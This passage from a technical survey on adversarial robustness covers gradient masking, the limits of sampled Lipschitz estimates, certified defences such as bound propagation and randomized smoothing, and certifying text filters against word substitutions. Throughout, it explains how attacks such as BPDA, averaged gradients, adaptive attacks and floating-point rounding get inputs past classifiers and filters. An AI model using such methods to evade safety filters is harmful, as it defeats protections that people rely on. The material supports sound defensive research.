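- **Stochastic gradients** vary because the defence makes random changes to the input or the network. The attacker averages the gradient over many random draws, a method called expectation over transformation.
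- **Vanishing or exploding gradients** become too small or too large to use, often because the defence runs the input through a long loop of computations. The attacker rewrites the problem in other variables to avoid differentiating through the loop.

Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences accepted at the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations. All nine were said to resist attackers with full access to the network, but none came with a proof. Seven relied on masked gradients. Athalye and colleagues' attacks broke six of these completely, leaving accuracies between 0% and 9%, and the seventh partially, leaving 55%. One of the two defences that did not rely on masked gradients was adversarial training against PGD, which retained 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10.

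*Gradient Masking and the Underestimated Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy* (2021) points out that masking can also be unintentional. In *Measuring the False Sense of Security*, Gomes (2022) found examples among networks trained only against one-step attacks. In one, the average gradient of the training loss was about 11 times as long as in an undefended network, but it pointed in an unhelpful direction. Masking of this kind need not inflate a score based on gradient length, but it would mislead an auditor who looks for the most dangerous direction.

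### Testing for masking

Athalye and colleagues listed five warning signs of masked gradients:

- One-step attacks work better than attacks with many steps.
- Attacks without access to gradients work better than attacks with access.
- Attacks with no limit on the size of the change sometimes fail.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples that gradient attacks miss.
- Allowing larger changes doesn't increase the success rate.

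They warned that these signs might not cover every case, but other researchers began to treat their absence as proof that a defence was sound. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) give a counterexample in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*. Parametric Noise Injection, a defence that adds random noise inside a network, shows none of the five signs. On 100 ImageNet classes, the best-performing version raised a ResNet-50's accuracy under a ten-step PGD attack from 50.94% to 63.40%. When the attack averaged 25 gradients at each step, that version's accuracy fell to 48.00%, below that of the network without noise. Popovic and colleagues recommend adding this averaged attack to the checklist, but say it may still miss some cases.

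Gomes measured masking by degree instead. One of the two best measures compares the direction of a one-step attack with that of a PGD attack. A similarity of 1 means that they point the same way, and 0 means that they are perpendicular. These are some of the CIFAR-10 results for changes of up to 8/255 per pixel value:

| Training method | Accuracy, one-step attack | Accuracy, PGD | Accuracy, AutoAttack | Similarity |
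|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 43.0% | 0% | 0% | 0.06 |
| Against one-step attacks | 77.0% | 0% | 0% | 0.07 |
| Against PGD | 35.0% | 29.5% | 27.5% | 0.72 |
| Adversarial Interpolation | 76.0% | 73.5% | 39.0% | 0.45 |

The second network looks very robust to a one-step attack but has no robustness to PGD. Its low similarity reflects this, but the undefended network's similarity is equally low, so we can't use it to tell a masked network from an ordinary one. Gomes acknowledges that the measures rest on intuition and experiments rather than theory, and that each architecture needs its own robust network for comparison.

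The measure also relies on PGD to approximate the worst direction, but gradient masking can make PGD fail too. Adversarial Interpolation, a published defence, kept 73.5% accuracy under PGD but only 39.0% under AutoAttack. For the staircase, both gradients are zero, so the similarity is undefined.

Defences continued to fail in this way long after 2018. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) found that two existing tests would have exposed masking in that defence. One was to plot the loss around an image. The plot was full of sharp spikes. Turning off the defence's randomness made it much smoother but left a significant local minimum where an attack could get stuck.

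Boytsov, Joshi and Condessa (2024), in *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks*, produced strong masking without any rounding or other step that blocks gradients. They put a small denoising network in front of a fixed classifier and trained the network for at most one pass through the data at a very low learning rate. A 50-step PGD attack with five restarts lowered accuracy by only a few percent, while a variant of BPDA succeeded almost every time.

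They then combined three such models and chose one at random for each query, which also defeated attacks that don't use gradients. One of these ensembles, built on adversarially trained classifiers, had 90.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, but only 18.2% under an adaptive attack they designed with full knowledge of the defence. Weng and colleagues assume in their reply that a designer can tell which layer needs replacing, but here that layer was an ordinary differentiable network.

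### Why a sampled maximum cannot certify a radius

Let M be the steepest slope in a sample and L the true maximum over the ball. M can't exceed L, so the margin divided by M is at least the margin divided by L. Sampling therefore gives a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant and an upper bound on the radius that the constant would certify. A guarantee needs an upper bound on the constant, which gives a lower bound on the radius. Finding a steeper slope in a sample disproves a claimed Lipschitz constant, but failing to find one doesn't confirm it.

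CLEVER's fitted endpoint is higher than M, but it may be above or below L. In Goodfellow's words, "an estimate of a bound is not a bound". Luo similarly judged in 2025 that such estimates work for large networks and are often close, but are not formal certificates.

The error can be large even without masking. The previous section used the score 1 + 0.1x₁ − x₂², whose boundary is about 0.999 from the origin. Suppose the input has 3,072 numbers, like a CIFAR-10 image, and the other 3,070 don't affect the score. In a ball of radius 5, the steepest slope is about 10, where |x₂| is close to 5. But a random point's distance from the origin is spread over all 3,072 numbers, so |x₂| is typically only about 0.09. Among 512,000 samples, the largest |x₂| would be about 0.43 and the steepest slope about 0.87. Dividing the margin of 1 by 0.87 gives a radius of 1.15, which extends past the boundary. The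 Weibull fit would increase the slope estimate, but it would have to extrapolate from slopes below 0.9 to a maximum of about 10.

An auditor could use samples to prove a bound on L if they also knew how fast the gradient can change. If it changes by at most K per unit of distance, and every point in the ball is within h of a sample, then L ≤ M + Kh. But covering a ball of radius R in d dimensions takes at least (R/h)^d balls of radius h. For a CIFAR-10 image, even h = 0.99R would require about 26 trillion samples. An auditor who knows K can prove a bound without these samples, because the gradient at x alone gives L ≤ ‖∇g(x)‖ + KR.

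## Methods that prove robustness throughout a norm ball

Three families of methods can prove that no input in a norm ball flips a classifier's decision. Lipschitz methods limit how fast the score can change. Bound propagation calculates a range that contains every score for inputs in the ball. Randomized smoothing adds noise to the input many times and takes the most common decision. All three cover every direction, but they fail to certify some inputs that are robust.

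### Multiplying the layers' Lipschitz constants

A layer can stretch the distance between two inputs by at most a factor of its Lipschitz constant, so the product of the layers' constants is an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant of the whole network. The constant is the spectral norm of the weight matrix for a linear layer and 1 for a ReLU. Dividing the margin by the product gives a certified radius, by the mean value argument from earlier.

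The bound is only as tight as the constants used to compute it. Luo and colleagues point out that earlier work used a constant of 1 for the sigmoid, when the exact value is 1/4. In a network with five sigmoid layers, using the exact value makes the certified radius 4⁵ = 1,024 times larger.

Even when each layer's constant is exact, their product can be far higher than the network's true constant. Suppose one layer multiplies its two inputs by 10 and 0.1, and the next multiplies them by 0.1 and 10. Each layer has a spectral norm of 10, so the product is 100. But together the layers return the input unchanged, so the true constant is 1 and the certified radius is 100 times smaller than it could be. Multiplying the norms amounts to assuming that the direction one layer stretches most is also the direction the next layer stretches most.

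Skip connections, which add a block's input to its output, make the bound even looser. A block that computes x + g(x) has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1 plus the constant of g. If g has a constant of 1, twelve such blocks give a bound of 2¹² = 4,096. Multiplying g by 0.1 in every block reduces this to about 3.1.

Auditors usually compute spectral norms by power iteration, and if they stop it too early, the underestimate can produce a false certificate.

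### Tighter bounds inside the ball

A global constant has to cover inputs that the attacker can't reach. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Training Certifiably Robust Neural Networks with Efficient Local Lipschitz Bounds*, reduce it by looking for ReLU units that never switch on inside the ball:

1. For each unit, compute a range that contains its input everywhere in the ball.
2. If the top of the range is zero or less, the unit always outputs zero. Delete its row from the weight matrix before it and its column from the matrix after it.
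3. Multiply the spectral norms of the matrices that remain.

Deleting rows or columns can't increase a spectral norm, so the resulting bound is never worse than the global one. Huang and colleagues also gave each unit a learned maximum output, so that a unit can be constant at the top of its range too. By rewarding constant units during training, they could delete more than 45% of the rows and columns. But the auditor has to repeat the calculation for every input.

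Hashemi, Ruths and Fazlyab (2020), in *Certifying Incremental Quadratic Constraints for Neural Networks via Convex Optimization*, avoid multiplying norms altogether. When the input to a ReLU changes by Δu, its output changes by some Δh between 0 and Δu, so Δh(Δu − Δh) can't be negative. Their method gives each unit's inequality a weight and searches for weights that together prove

‖change in output‖² ≤ ρ‖change in input‖²

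with the smallest possible ρ. The square root of ρ is the Lipschitz bound. The search is a semidefinite program, a kind of optimization problem that standard software can solve. For the two-layer example, with ReLUs between the layers, it finds the exact constant of 1 because it tracks each unit through both layers.

This accuracy takes a lot of computation. Huang and colleagues say that semidefinite and exact integer methods are typically practical only for small networks that have already been trained.

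### Training a network to have a small constant

Leino and colleagues trained the network so that the cheap global bound would be good enough. Their "abstain" output, mentioned earlier, is an extra logit. If class j has the highest of the usual logits, the extra one is

max over i ≠ j of [yᵢ + (Kᵢ + Kⱼ)ε]

where yᵢ is the logit of class i and Kᵢ bounds how fast it can change. This is the highest value a rival could reach if its logit rose as fast as possible while the winner's fell as fast as possible. With logits of 5 and 2 and constants of 1, the abstain output is 4 for ε = 1, so the network answers and its answer is certified. For ε = 2 it is 6, and the network abstains.

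"Abstain" is never the correct label in training, so the network is penalised whenever it can't certify a correct answer. This penalty lowers the network's constants. The constants are fixed after training, so computing a certificate takes almost no extra time.

Leino and colleagues proved that if local Lipschitz constants certify a classifier at a finite set of inputs, another classifier exists that gives the same answers at those inputs and can be certified there using its global constant. The second classifier's score grows in proportion to the distance from a boundary drawn midway between inputs with different labels. The proof does not show that training will find such a classifier.

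Leino (2023), in *Limitations of Piecewise Linearity for Efficient Robustness Certification*, identifies one obstacle. Networks made of ReLUs have decision boundaries with flat faces and sharp corners. The points at distance ε from a corner form a rounded surface, but a Lipschitz certificate follows the score's level curves, which have flat faces too. Leino considers a corner where d perpendicular faces meet and a cube of width ε beside it that the certificate can't cover. The share of the cube that really lies within ε of the corner is

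π^(d/2) / (Γ(d/2 + 1) · 2^d)

where Γ extends the factorial to fractions. This share is 79% for two dimensions and 0.25% for ten. In ten dimensions, then, more than 99% of the uncertified points in the cube are robust. A larger network can approximate the rounded surface with many small faces, but this uses up capacity. Leino suggests smooth activation functions instead.

Hu, Leino and colleagues (2023), in *A Recipe for Improved Certifiable Robustness*, found that capacity was a practical problem as well. Networks with tightly controlled constants struggled to fit even their training data. Hu and colleagues added eight large layers whose weight matrices are orthogonal, meaning that they preserve lengths and so have a constant of exactly 1. They also trained on three artificial images for every real one. Their results, with distances in the 2-norm, were:

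| Dataset | Accuracy without attack | Correct and certified at 36/255 | At 72/255 | At 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 87.0% | 78.1% | 66.6% | 53.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 62.1% | 50.1% | 38.5% | 29.0% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 48.4% | 37.0% | 26.8% | 18.6% |
| ImageNet | 49.0% | 38.3% | – | – |

Huang and colleagues' local bounds had certified 60.7% at the smallest radius on CIFAR-10. The artificial images account for much of the gain, since the same network trained without them certified only 69.2%. Hu and colleagues think these images help because they are easier to classify on average, which leaves the network more capacity for a robust boundary.

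These radii are small. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, each on a scale from 0 to 1 that is divided into 255 steps of brightness. A radius of 36/255 lets an attacker change one value by 36 steps, but an attacker who changes every value equally can move each by only 36/√3072 ≈ 0.65 of a step.

### Why attention breaks the global bound

Hu and colleagues left out attention because it has no global Lipschitz constant. An attention layer replaces each token's vector with a weighted average over all the tokens. The weights depend on products of the vectors, so the layer's slope can grow without limit.

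Two tokens that are single numbers, x₁ and x₂, are enough to show this. With all the layer's own weights set to 1, the new value of the first token is

w·x₁ + (1 − w)·x₂, where w = σ(x₁² − x₁x₂)

and σ is the sigmoid function. At x₁ = 0, the slope with respect to x₁ is 1/2 + x₂²/4. It is 25.5 when x₂ is 10 and about 2,500 when x₂ is 100, so no finite number bounds it for all inputs. Layer normalization, another standard part of language models, has a similar problem because it divides by a standard deviation that can be arbitrarily close to zero.

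If the inputs are bounded, attention does have a finite constant. Luo and colleagues review several formulas for it, including one that Yudin and colleagues published in 2025. For a sequence x, it limits the slope of one attention head to

‖V‖(‖P‖ + 2‖x‖²‖A‖m)

where V is the matrix that transforms the tokens before averaging, P holds the attention weights, A is the matrix used to compare tokens, and m is the largest spectral norm of the derivative of softmax, the function that produces the weights. Since P and m depend on x, this is a limit at one point. To cover a region, an auditor can use the facts that m never exceeds 1/2 and that ‖P‖ never exceeds √n for n tokens. If ‖x‖ is at most R throughout the region, the bound becomes

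‖V‖(√n + R²‖A‖)

For 100 tokens with vectors of length 10 or less, R is at most 100. If V and A have norms of 1, the bound is 10,010 for a single head and about 100 million for two such layers in a row. Dividing a margin by 100 million gives a certified radius close to zero.

Yudin and colleagues' training method, JaSMin, penalises a quantity related to m, which is small when attention concentrates on one token or spreads evenly over many. With two tokens, m is 2w(1 − w), or about 0.0001 if their attention scores differ by 10. But an attacker who can reduce that difference to zero raises m to 1/2. Like a small gradient, a small m at the starting input does not certify robustness unless it stays small throughout the ball.

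Other researchers have changed attention itself. Kim and colleagues (2021) compare tokens by distance instead of by dot product, which gives a bound on the Lipschitz constant that doesn't depend on the size of the inputs. The bound still grows with the number of tokens n, roughly as √n·log n, so it is about 20 times larger for 10,000 tokens than for 100. LipsFormer, a 2023 design, scales token vectors to a fixed length, but its bound can grow as n². In 2026, Luo and colleagues still described limiting the Lipschitz constant of transformers as an open problem.

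### Interval and linear bound propagation

Bound propagation starts with a range for each input number and computes a range for every unit, layer by layer, up to the score. If the bottom of the score's range is above the cut-off, a filter blocks every input in the starting region.

Consider a filter that blocks when its score is above zero, with the score

z = 2.5 − max(0, x₁ + x₂) − max(0, x₁ − x₂)

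The attacker starts at (0, 0) and can change each input by up to 1. The true lowest score in this square is 0.5, so the filter is robust there.

Interval propagation handles each unit separately. To find a unit's lower bound, it multiplies positive weights by the inputs' lower bounds and negative weights by their upper bounds, then adds the results. Both sums in the example range from −2 to 2, so both ReLU outputs range from 0 to 2. The lowest possible score is then 2.5 − 2 − 2 = −1.5, which is negative, so the certificate fails. The first unit reaches 2 only at (1, 1) and the second only at (1, −1), but interval propagation calculates the bound as if both could happen at once.

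Linear bound propagation keeps track of how each unit depends on the inputs. A ReLU whose input u ranges from l to h, with l below zero and h above it, never exceeds the straight line

h(u − l)/(h − l)

Here the line is u/2 + 1. Adding the lines for the two units gives (x₁ + x₂)/2 + 1 + (x₁ − x₂)/2 + 1 = x₁ + 2. The x₂ terms cancel, so the sum is at most 3 and the score is at least −0.5. This bound is tighter but still negative, so it doesn't certify robustness.

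The remaining error comes from units whose inputs can be positive or negative, which researchers call unstable. A unit that is always on or always off needs no approximation. Branch and bound therefore splits an unstable unit into two cases and checks each separately:

- **First unit off:** only the second unit can reduce the score, by at most 2, so the score is at least 0.5.
- **First unit on:** the lower bound is still −0.5, so this case needs another split.
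- **First unit on, second unit off:** the score falls by x₁ + x₂, which is at most 2.
- **Both units on:** the score falls by 2x₁, which is also at most 2.

Every final case gives a score of at least 0.5, so the whole square is certified.

Both layers of the same filter have a spectral norm of √2, so the Lipschitz method multiplies them to get 2 and certifies a radius of 2.5/2 = 1.25 in the 2-norm. This is the exact distance to the boundary. But the corners of the square are 1.41 from the centre, so the certificate does not cover the whole square, even though the filter is robust throughout it.

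With k unstable units, there are up to 2^k cases. Researchers have therefore tried to train networks with fewer unstable units, or to replace the most troublesome ones. *Lipschitz-aware Linearity Grafting for Certified Robustness* takes the second approach. It chooses units that are often unstable and have wide ranges and strong connections to the next layer, replaces their ReLUs with straight lines, and trains the network further. Its 2025 experiments used networks with up to 17 million parameters, and on CIFAR-10 the attacker could change each pixel value by up to 2/255. Verification of the largest network occasionally ran out of memory.

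The paper also states that replacing an unstable ReLU with a line of slope 1 or less can't increase the network's local Lipschitz constant, but this isn't true in general. For example, the function max(0, x) − max(0, −x) equals x, so its slope is 1 everywhere. Replacing the first ReLU with its input gives x − max(0, −x), which has a slope of 2 for negative x. An auditor therefore has to verify the altered network instead of assuming the change made it safer.

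### Why exact verification is hard

Leino cites a 2017 proof by Katz and colleagues that exact verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete.

Take a logical formula made of clauses such as "a or b or not c", and ask whether some choice of true and false makes every clause true. This is the satisfiability problem, which is NP-complete. Now build a filter with one input between 0 and 1 for each variable, where 1 means true. Its score is the sum of two kinds of terms:

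- for each clause, such as the one above, max(0, 1 − a − b − (1 − c))
- for each variable x, the smaller of x and 1 − x, which a ReLU can compute as x − max(0, 2x − 1)

No term can be negative. A variable's term is zero only when its input is 0 or 1, and a clause's term is then zero only when the clause is true. The score therefore reaches zero somewhere in the box if and only if the formula has a solution. The box is an ∞-norm ball of radius 1/2 around the input whose entries are all 1/2, so deciding whether this filter can be evaded means solving the logical problem.

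Unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt, no method can be fast on every ReLU network, never wrong and always able to decide. Lipschitz bounds and simple bound propagation are fast and never wrong, but leave some cases undecided. Branch and bound decides every case but can take exponential time. Huang and colleagues note that finding the exact Lipschitz constant is also NP-hard in general. These are worst-case results, and a particular network, such as the two-unit filter above, may be much easier.

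### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing works on almost any classifier, including one with attention, because it uses only the classifier's decisions. It defines a new classifier that returns the decision the original is most likely to make when Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ is added to each input number. The certificate applies to this smoothed classifier.

Suppose the original filter has two outcomes and blocks a noisy input centred on x with probability p. How far can the probability of blocking fall if an attacker moves x a distance t in some direction u?

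1. Moving the input moves the whole cloud of noise. The two clouds overlap, so many noisy inputs are likely under both.
2. Among all filters that block with probability p at x, the worst one gives up blocking exactly where the moved cloud is most likely relative to the original one. This is the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result from statistics.
3. For Gaussian noise, that ratio depends only on the position along u. The worst filter therefore blocks everything on one side of a flat boundary perpendicular to u.
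4. To block with probability p, that boundary must lie at distance σΦ⁻¹(p) from x, where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution.
5. After the step, the boundary is only σΦ⁻¹(p) − t away, so the filter blocks with probability Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − t/σ).

The smoothed filter keeps blocking as long as this probability exceeds 1/2, which it does for every t below

r = σΦ⁻¹(p)

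The radius doesn't depend on the direction u, so it is the same in every direction. Step 5 also implies that Φ⁻¹(p) changes by at most 1/σ per unit of distance, so smoothing produces a function with a known Lipschitz constant, however steep the original classifier is.

For σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(p) is about 2.326, so the radius is about 1.16 in the 2-norm. On an image with 3,072 numbers, changing every number by a gives a 2-norm of a√3072 ≈ 55.4a. If an attacker can change all the numbers at once, the certificate therefore guarantees safety only for changes of up to 1.16/55.4 ≈ 0.021 per number, or about 5 of the 255 brightness steps. For a 224-by-224-pixel colour image, the same radius allows less than one step.

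If the original filter has a flat boundary, smoothing gives the exact distance. In the toy filter from earlier sections, the point (1, 1) is 0.4 from the boundary. With σ = 0.5, the filter blocks with probability Φ(0.8) ≈ 0.79 there, and the formula returns 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. For curved boundaries, the worst case in step 2 may be much worse than the actual filter, so the certificate is smaller than it could be.

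The auditor can't compute p exactly, so they estimate it from samples and use a lower confidence limit for p in the formula. The certificate therefore has an error probability, usually 0.1%. The number of samples also limits the radius. Even if 100,000 samples all give the same decision, the lower limit for p is 0.001^(1/100,000) ≈ 0.99993, so the radius can't exceed about 3.8σ. Doubling that maximum without changing σ would take roughly 500 trillion samples. The auditor can use more noise instead, but too much noise hides the features the classifier needs.

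Hu and colleagues compared their Lipschitz network with smoothing methods published between 2019 and 2022. These are the shares of CIFAR-10 images that each method classified correctly and certified, by 2-norm radius:

| Method | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothing, as introduced in 2019 | 61.0% | 43.0% | 32.0% | 22.0% |
| Best smoothing result at each radius | 79.3% | 65.5% | 51.9% | 39.8% |
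| Hu and colleagues' Lipschitz network | 69.5% | 52.2% | 41.7% | 35.1% |

At every radius, the best smoothing method certified more images than Hu and colleagues' network, but the original 2019 smoothing method certified fewer. Smoothing has to run the classifier many times for each image, so researchers usually test it on only 1% of ImageNet's validation images. Hu and colleagues could certify the full set.

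### Certificates that differ by direction

A round ball can extend no further than the nearest point of the decision boundary, so its radius doesn't show how much further an input could move in other directions without changing class. An auditor who wants to know that distance for particular directions needs a certificate with a different shape.

Smoothing can provide one if the noise is stronger in some directions than in others. Let Σ be the covariance matrix of the noise. Rescaling the input space turns this noise back into ordinary round noise, and the same proof then certifies every change δ that satisfies

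√(δᵀΣ⁻¹δ) < Φ⁻¹(p)

This region is an ellipsoid that extends a distance of Φ⁻¹(p)/√(uᵀΣ⁻¹u) along a unit vector u. For example, if the noise has standard deviations of 0.5 and 2 along two inputs and p is still 0.99, the region extends 1.16 along the first input, 4.65 along the second and 1.60 in the direction halfway between them.

ANCER sets a separate noise level for each input coordinate. It uses gradient-based optimization to maximize the volume of the certified ellipsoid, while requiring the ellipsoid to contain the round ball that ordinary smoothing would certify. Its extension, RANCER, can also rotate the ellipsoid, so its axes don't have to line up with the input coordinates.

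The toy filter shows why rotation can matter. Its boundary is 0.4 away in the direction (0.6, 0.8). An ellipse with half-widths A and B along the two inputs stays on the right side of the boundary only if

0.36A² + 0.64B² ≤ 0.16

To contain the round ball, A and B must both be at least 0.4, and the only solution is A = B = 0.4. An ellipse aligned with the inputs therefore can't improve on the circle. A rotated ellipse can extend 0.4 towards the boundary and any distance along it, if the noise along the boundary is strong enough. Unlike a list of singular values, this ellipse proves that the filter is safe in the directions in which the ellipse is long.

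Choosing the noise separately for each image makes the smoothed classifier a different function at each image. A proof at x assumes the same noise at x + δ, but the method might choose different noise there. ANCER therefore stores the regions it has already certified and prevents new regions with a different label from overlapping them. An auditor can avoid the problem by fixing one covariance matrix in advance, but then the ellipsoid can't adapt to each input.

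Bound propagation can also give different limits for different inputs, without adding noise, because the auditor can start from a box with unequal sides. In the two-unit filter above, no attack succeeds if each input changes by less than 1.25. If the first input changes by at most 1, the second can change by anything less than 1.5.

Neither shape fully shows how robustness varies by direction. A certificate may cover only a short distance in some direction because an attack exists there or because the method is loose there, and only finding an attack or using an exact method can determine which.

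### Rounding errors can invalidate a proof

The proofs above are about real numbers, but computers round. Suppose a filter blocks when its score is above zero, and its score is

5 − ((x + 10⁸) − 10⁸)

In exact arithmetic this equals 5 − x, with a slope of −1 everywhere. In ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, numbers near 10⁸ are 8 apart. When x is 3.9, the computer rounds x + 10⁸ down to 10⁸ and gets a score of 5. When x is 4.1, it rounds up to 10⁸ + 8 and gets −3. Dividing the computed margin of 5 by the slope's size would certify a radius of 5, but raising x from 3.9 to 4.1 makes the score negative and gets the input through the filter.

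Rounding errors in real networks are usually much smaller. They matter most when an input barely passes the certificate's test, and an attacker can search for such inputs. Bound propagation can account for rounding errors by rounding every lower bound down and every upper bound up, as long as the bounds also cover the rounding in the classifier itself. For a Lipschitz certificate, the auditor can require a margin larger than the worst rounding error.

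Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, point to differential privacy, which also relies on mathematical guarantees. When researchers in that field examined how systems worked in practice, they found rounding problems and developed attacks based on floating-point arithmetic. Cullen and colleagues recommend that certification researchers follow the example of OpenDP, an open library for differential privacy whose developers check both the proofs and the code.

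### The case against relying on certificates

Cullen and colleagues argue that certificates, as researchers currently present them, may provide more "security theater" than security. One of their reasons, mentioned earlier, is that a certified decision can be wrong. Another is that an input can receive a certificate after an attacker has altered it. They also describe a randomised classifier that predicts the same class with probability 0.75 for every input. Smoothing with σ = 0.5 would certify a radius of 0.34 around each input, although the classifier is useless.

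Cullen and colleagues conclude that a certificate gives no information about whether someone has tampered with the input. This is correct if the attacker's changes have no known limit. But if an attacker made the input x from some original input x₀ by a change no larger than r, and the filter's decision at x has a certificate of radius r, then the decision at x₀ must be the same. Any mistake was therefore already there before the attack. Cullen and colleagues accept that the guarantee holds for attackers with a known limit, which leaves the question of whether such a limit exists in practice.

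Cullen and colleagues also report that attackers can use certificates to search more efficiently, because they can skip inputs within the certified radius. They recommend showing certificates only to people with trusted access to the model. Hiding certificates offers limited protection, because anyone who has the network can compute its Lipschitz bounds, and anyone who can query the original classifier often enough can run the smoothing procedure. A certificate also remains true after an attacker learns it, so the attacker still has to make a change larger than the radius.

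Cullen and colleagues accept the objection that partial protection is better than none, but think the word "guarantee" may lead organisations to neglect other defences. They also consider the objection that certification is still basic research for technical users, who can be expected to know its limits. They answer that these users have to explain the limits to people who don't know them. Both answers concern how people describe and use certificates, not whether the proofs are correct.

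The threat model is a more serious limitation. Rotating or shifting an image slightly can change thousands of pixel values by large amounts, taking it outside any ball that current methods can certify. A certificate for one norm can also shrink greatly when the attacker uses another, as in the fall from 1.16 to 0.021. Cullen and colleagues suggest developing certificates for the changes that attackers actually make, including edits to sequences such as text.

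## Text filters and the changes an attacker can make

The certificates in the previous section allow each input number to change by any small amount, but a prompt is a sequence of tokens from a fixed vocabulary. No valid prompt lies halfway between one that ends in "lock" and one that ends in "door". To take derivatives, an auditor has to use embeddings, the lists of numbers that a language model looks up for each token. A direction in embedding space is a threat only if some text lies along it.

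### Directions that no text follows

Suppose a filter has a vocabulary of 50,000 words and represents each word by an embedding of 300 numbers. A 20-word prompt is then a point in 6,000 dimensions. Replacing one word moves this point in one of about a million directions, but a random direction is typically at least 86 degrees away from all of them. Replacing any number of words gives about 10^94 possible prompts, and a random direction is still typically at least 74 degrees away from the direction to any of them. The step must also be exactly the right length, because a step that stops short of the new word's embedding doesn't correspond to any text.

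Conversely, a small edit can move a prompt a large distance. Suppose a prompt has 20 words, the embeddings of any two words are a distance D apart, and the empty slot after the last word counts as another word. Replacing one word moves the prompt by D. Inserting a word at the front shifts every other word along by one place, so all 21 positions can change and the prompt can move by √21·D ≈ 4.6D, even if the meaning barely changes. A ball around the original prompt that is large enough to include that insertion also includes every other 20-word prompt, because replacing all 20 words moves the prompt by only √20·D.

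### Predicting the effect of replacing one token

The first-order expansion still gives an estimate for a replacement. If e(w) is the embedding of token w, and ∇ᵢz holds the slopes of the score with respect to the embedding at position i, then replacing w with w′ at that position changes the score by approximately

(e(w′) − e(w))·∇ᵢz

One backward pass gives the slopes at every position, and estimating the effect of each replacement then takes only one dot product. Measuring the effects of the million replacements above directly would require running the filter a million times.

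The error is at most ½K‖e(w′) − e(w)‖², where K is the curvature bound from earlier. This error becomes negligible for images when the step is small enough, but the auditor can't make the step smaller for text because the distance between two words is fixed.

An earlier example used the score 1 + 0.1x₁ − x₂². Suppose x₁ and x₂ are the embedding of one word, which starts at (0, 0), and the attacker has two possible replacements:

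| Embedding of the replacement | Predicted change | Actual change | New score |
|---|---|---|---|
| (−3, 0.2) | −0.3 | −0.34 | 0.66 |
| (1, 2) | +0.1 | −3.9 | −2.9 |

The estimate is close for the first word but has the wrong sign for the second, the one that gets through the filter.

Replacements can also interact. Suppose the score is 1 − x₁x₂, where x₁ belongs to one word and x₂ to another, and both start at 0. Changing either word alone has no effect on the score, but changing both numbers to 2 lowers it by 4. An auditor who measured replacements only one at a time would miss this drop, even if each measurement were exact.

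There is some indirect evidence that these errors matter in trained classifiers. Bouri, Erradi and Saoud (2026), in *S-GBT*, trained text classifiers with a penalty on the slopes of the network, then added a penalty on its second derivatives. They tested both versions with an attack that searches for combinations of synonym replacements. For a convolutional network that sorts questions by topic, the second penalty raised accuracy under attack from 67.3% to 90.7%. They attribute the improvement to interactions between replaced words, which second derivatives capture. They did not compare predicted changes in the output with measured ones.

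The reported accuracy under attack covers only texts that the network classified correctly before the attack. The second penalty lowered accuracy on unaltered questions from 72.8% to 63.3%, but the share of all questions that the network classified correctly both before and after the attack rose from about 49% to 57%. For a convolutional network that classifies film reviews, this share fell from 76% to 73%.

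The paper calls the 90.7% "certified robust accuracy", but it is the result of an attack, not a proof. The paper does prove a bound on how far an output can change:

Σ Mⱼ|δⱼ| + ½ΣΣ Tⱼₖ|δⱼ||δₖ|

Here δ is the change to the input, M bounds the slopes everywhere, and T bounds the second derivatives. Because M applies everywhere, the first term is a valid bound by itself, and adding the second can only loosen it. The earlier curvature bound does not have this problem because it starts from the slopes at the original input.

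### Certifying every combination of listed substitutes

A certificate can cover a set of edits instead of a set of directions. In *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) gave each word a list of up to eight similar words and let the attacker replace any number of words with others from their lists. A typical film review in their tests had about 10^31 variants, too many to check one by one.

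For each word, one method draws the smallest box that contains the embeddings of the word and its substitutes, then uses interval propagation to bound the score over all the boxes at once. The boxes also contain points that aren't words. For example, if two substitutes have embeddings (0, 0) and (1, 1), their box includes (0, 1). A filter with the score 0.5 + x₁ − x₂ gives both words 0.5, but the lowest score in the box is −0.5, so the method can't certify the filter.

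Jia and colleagues therefore trained the network to keep these bounds tight, including a layer that rearranges the embeddings before the boxes are drawn around them. Without this layer, they could not certify more than 52.2% of reviews in their development set. These are the results for a convolutional network on 1,000 test reviews:

| Training | Correct under attack | Correct and certified |
|---|---|---|
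| Standard | 7.9% | 0.1% |
| With extra examples containing random substitutions | 35.2% | 0.3% |
| With interval bounds | 75.0% | 74.2% |

The true robust accuracy lies between the two columns, which differ by less than one percentage point for the last network. Certifying all 1,000 reviews took 5 seconds, while the attack took over three hours. Training took two to four times as long as usual, and accuracy on unaltered reviews fell from 89% to 81%.

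The method also certified a small network with attention, because the boxes limit the inputs, but it doesn't extend well to deep language models. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022) reports that interval bounds could not certify BERT, a widely used transformer, because the bounds grow exponentially with network depth. The paper's own method, which uses smoothing, certified 76.45% of film reviews.

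*CluCERT* (2025), a more recent smoothing method designed for large language models, limits the number of replaced words. It keeps a random selection of s words from a text of n words, recovers a text from them and classifies the result. If the attacker has replaced d words, the selection misses all of them with probability

C(n − d, s)/C(n, s)

where C(n, s) is the number of ways to choose s words from n. Whenever this happens, the original and the altered text give the same result. For 100 words, a selection of 10 and 5 replacements, the probability is about 58%, so the attacker can change the probability of any decision by at most 0.42. A filter that blocks the original in 95% of selections must then block the altered text in at least 53%. With six replacements, this guarantee falls below half. *CluCERT* adds a factor for how stable the decisions are when the wording changes but the meaning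 doesn't.

### Counting character edits

Substitution certificates don't cover insertions or deletions. The Levenshtein distance between two texts is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one into the other. Boxes can't represent the set of texts within a given Levenshtein distance, because insertions and deletions change the length of the input. Even if the attacker can replace only one character, that character could be anywhere, so every position needs a box that contains the whole alphabet, and together these boxes contain every text of the same length.

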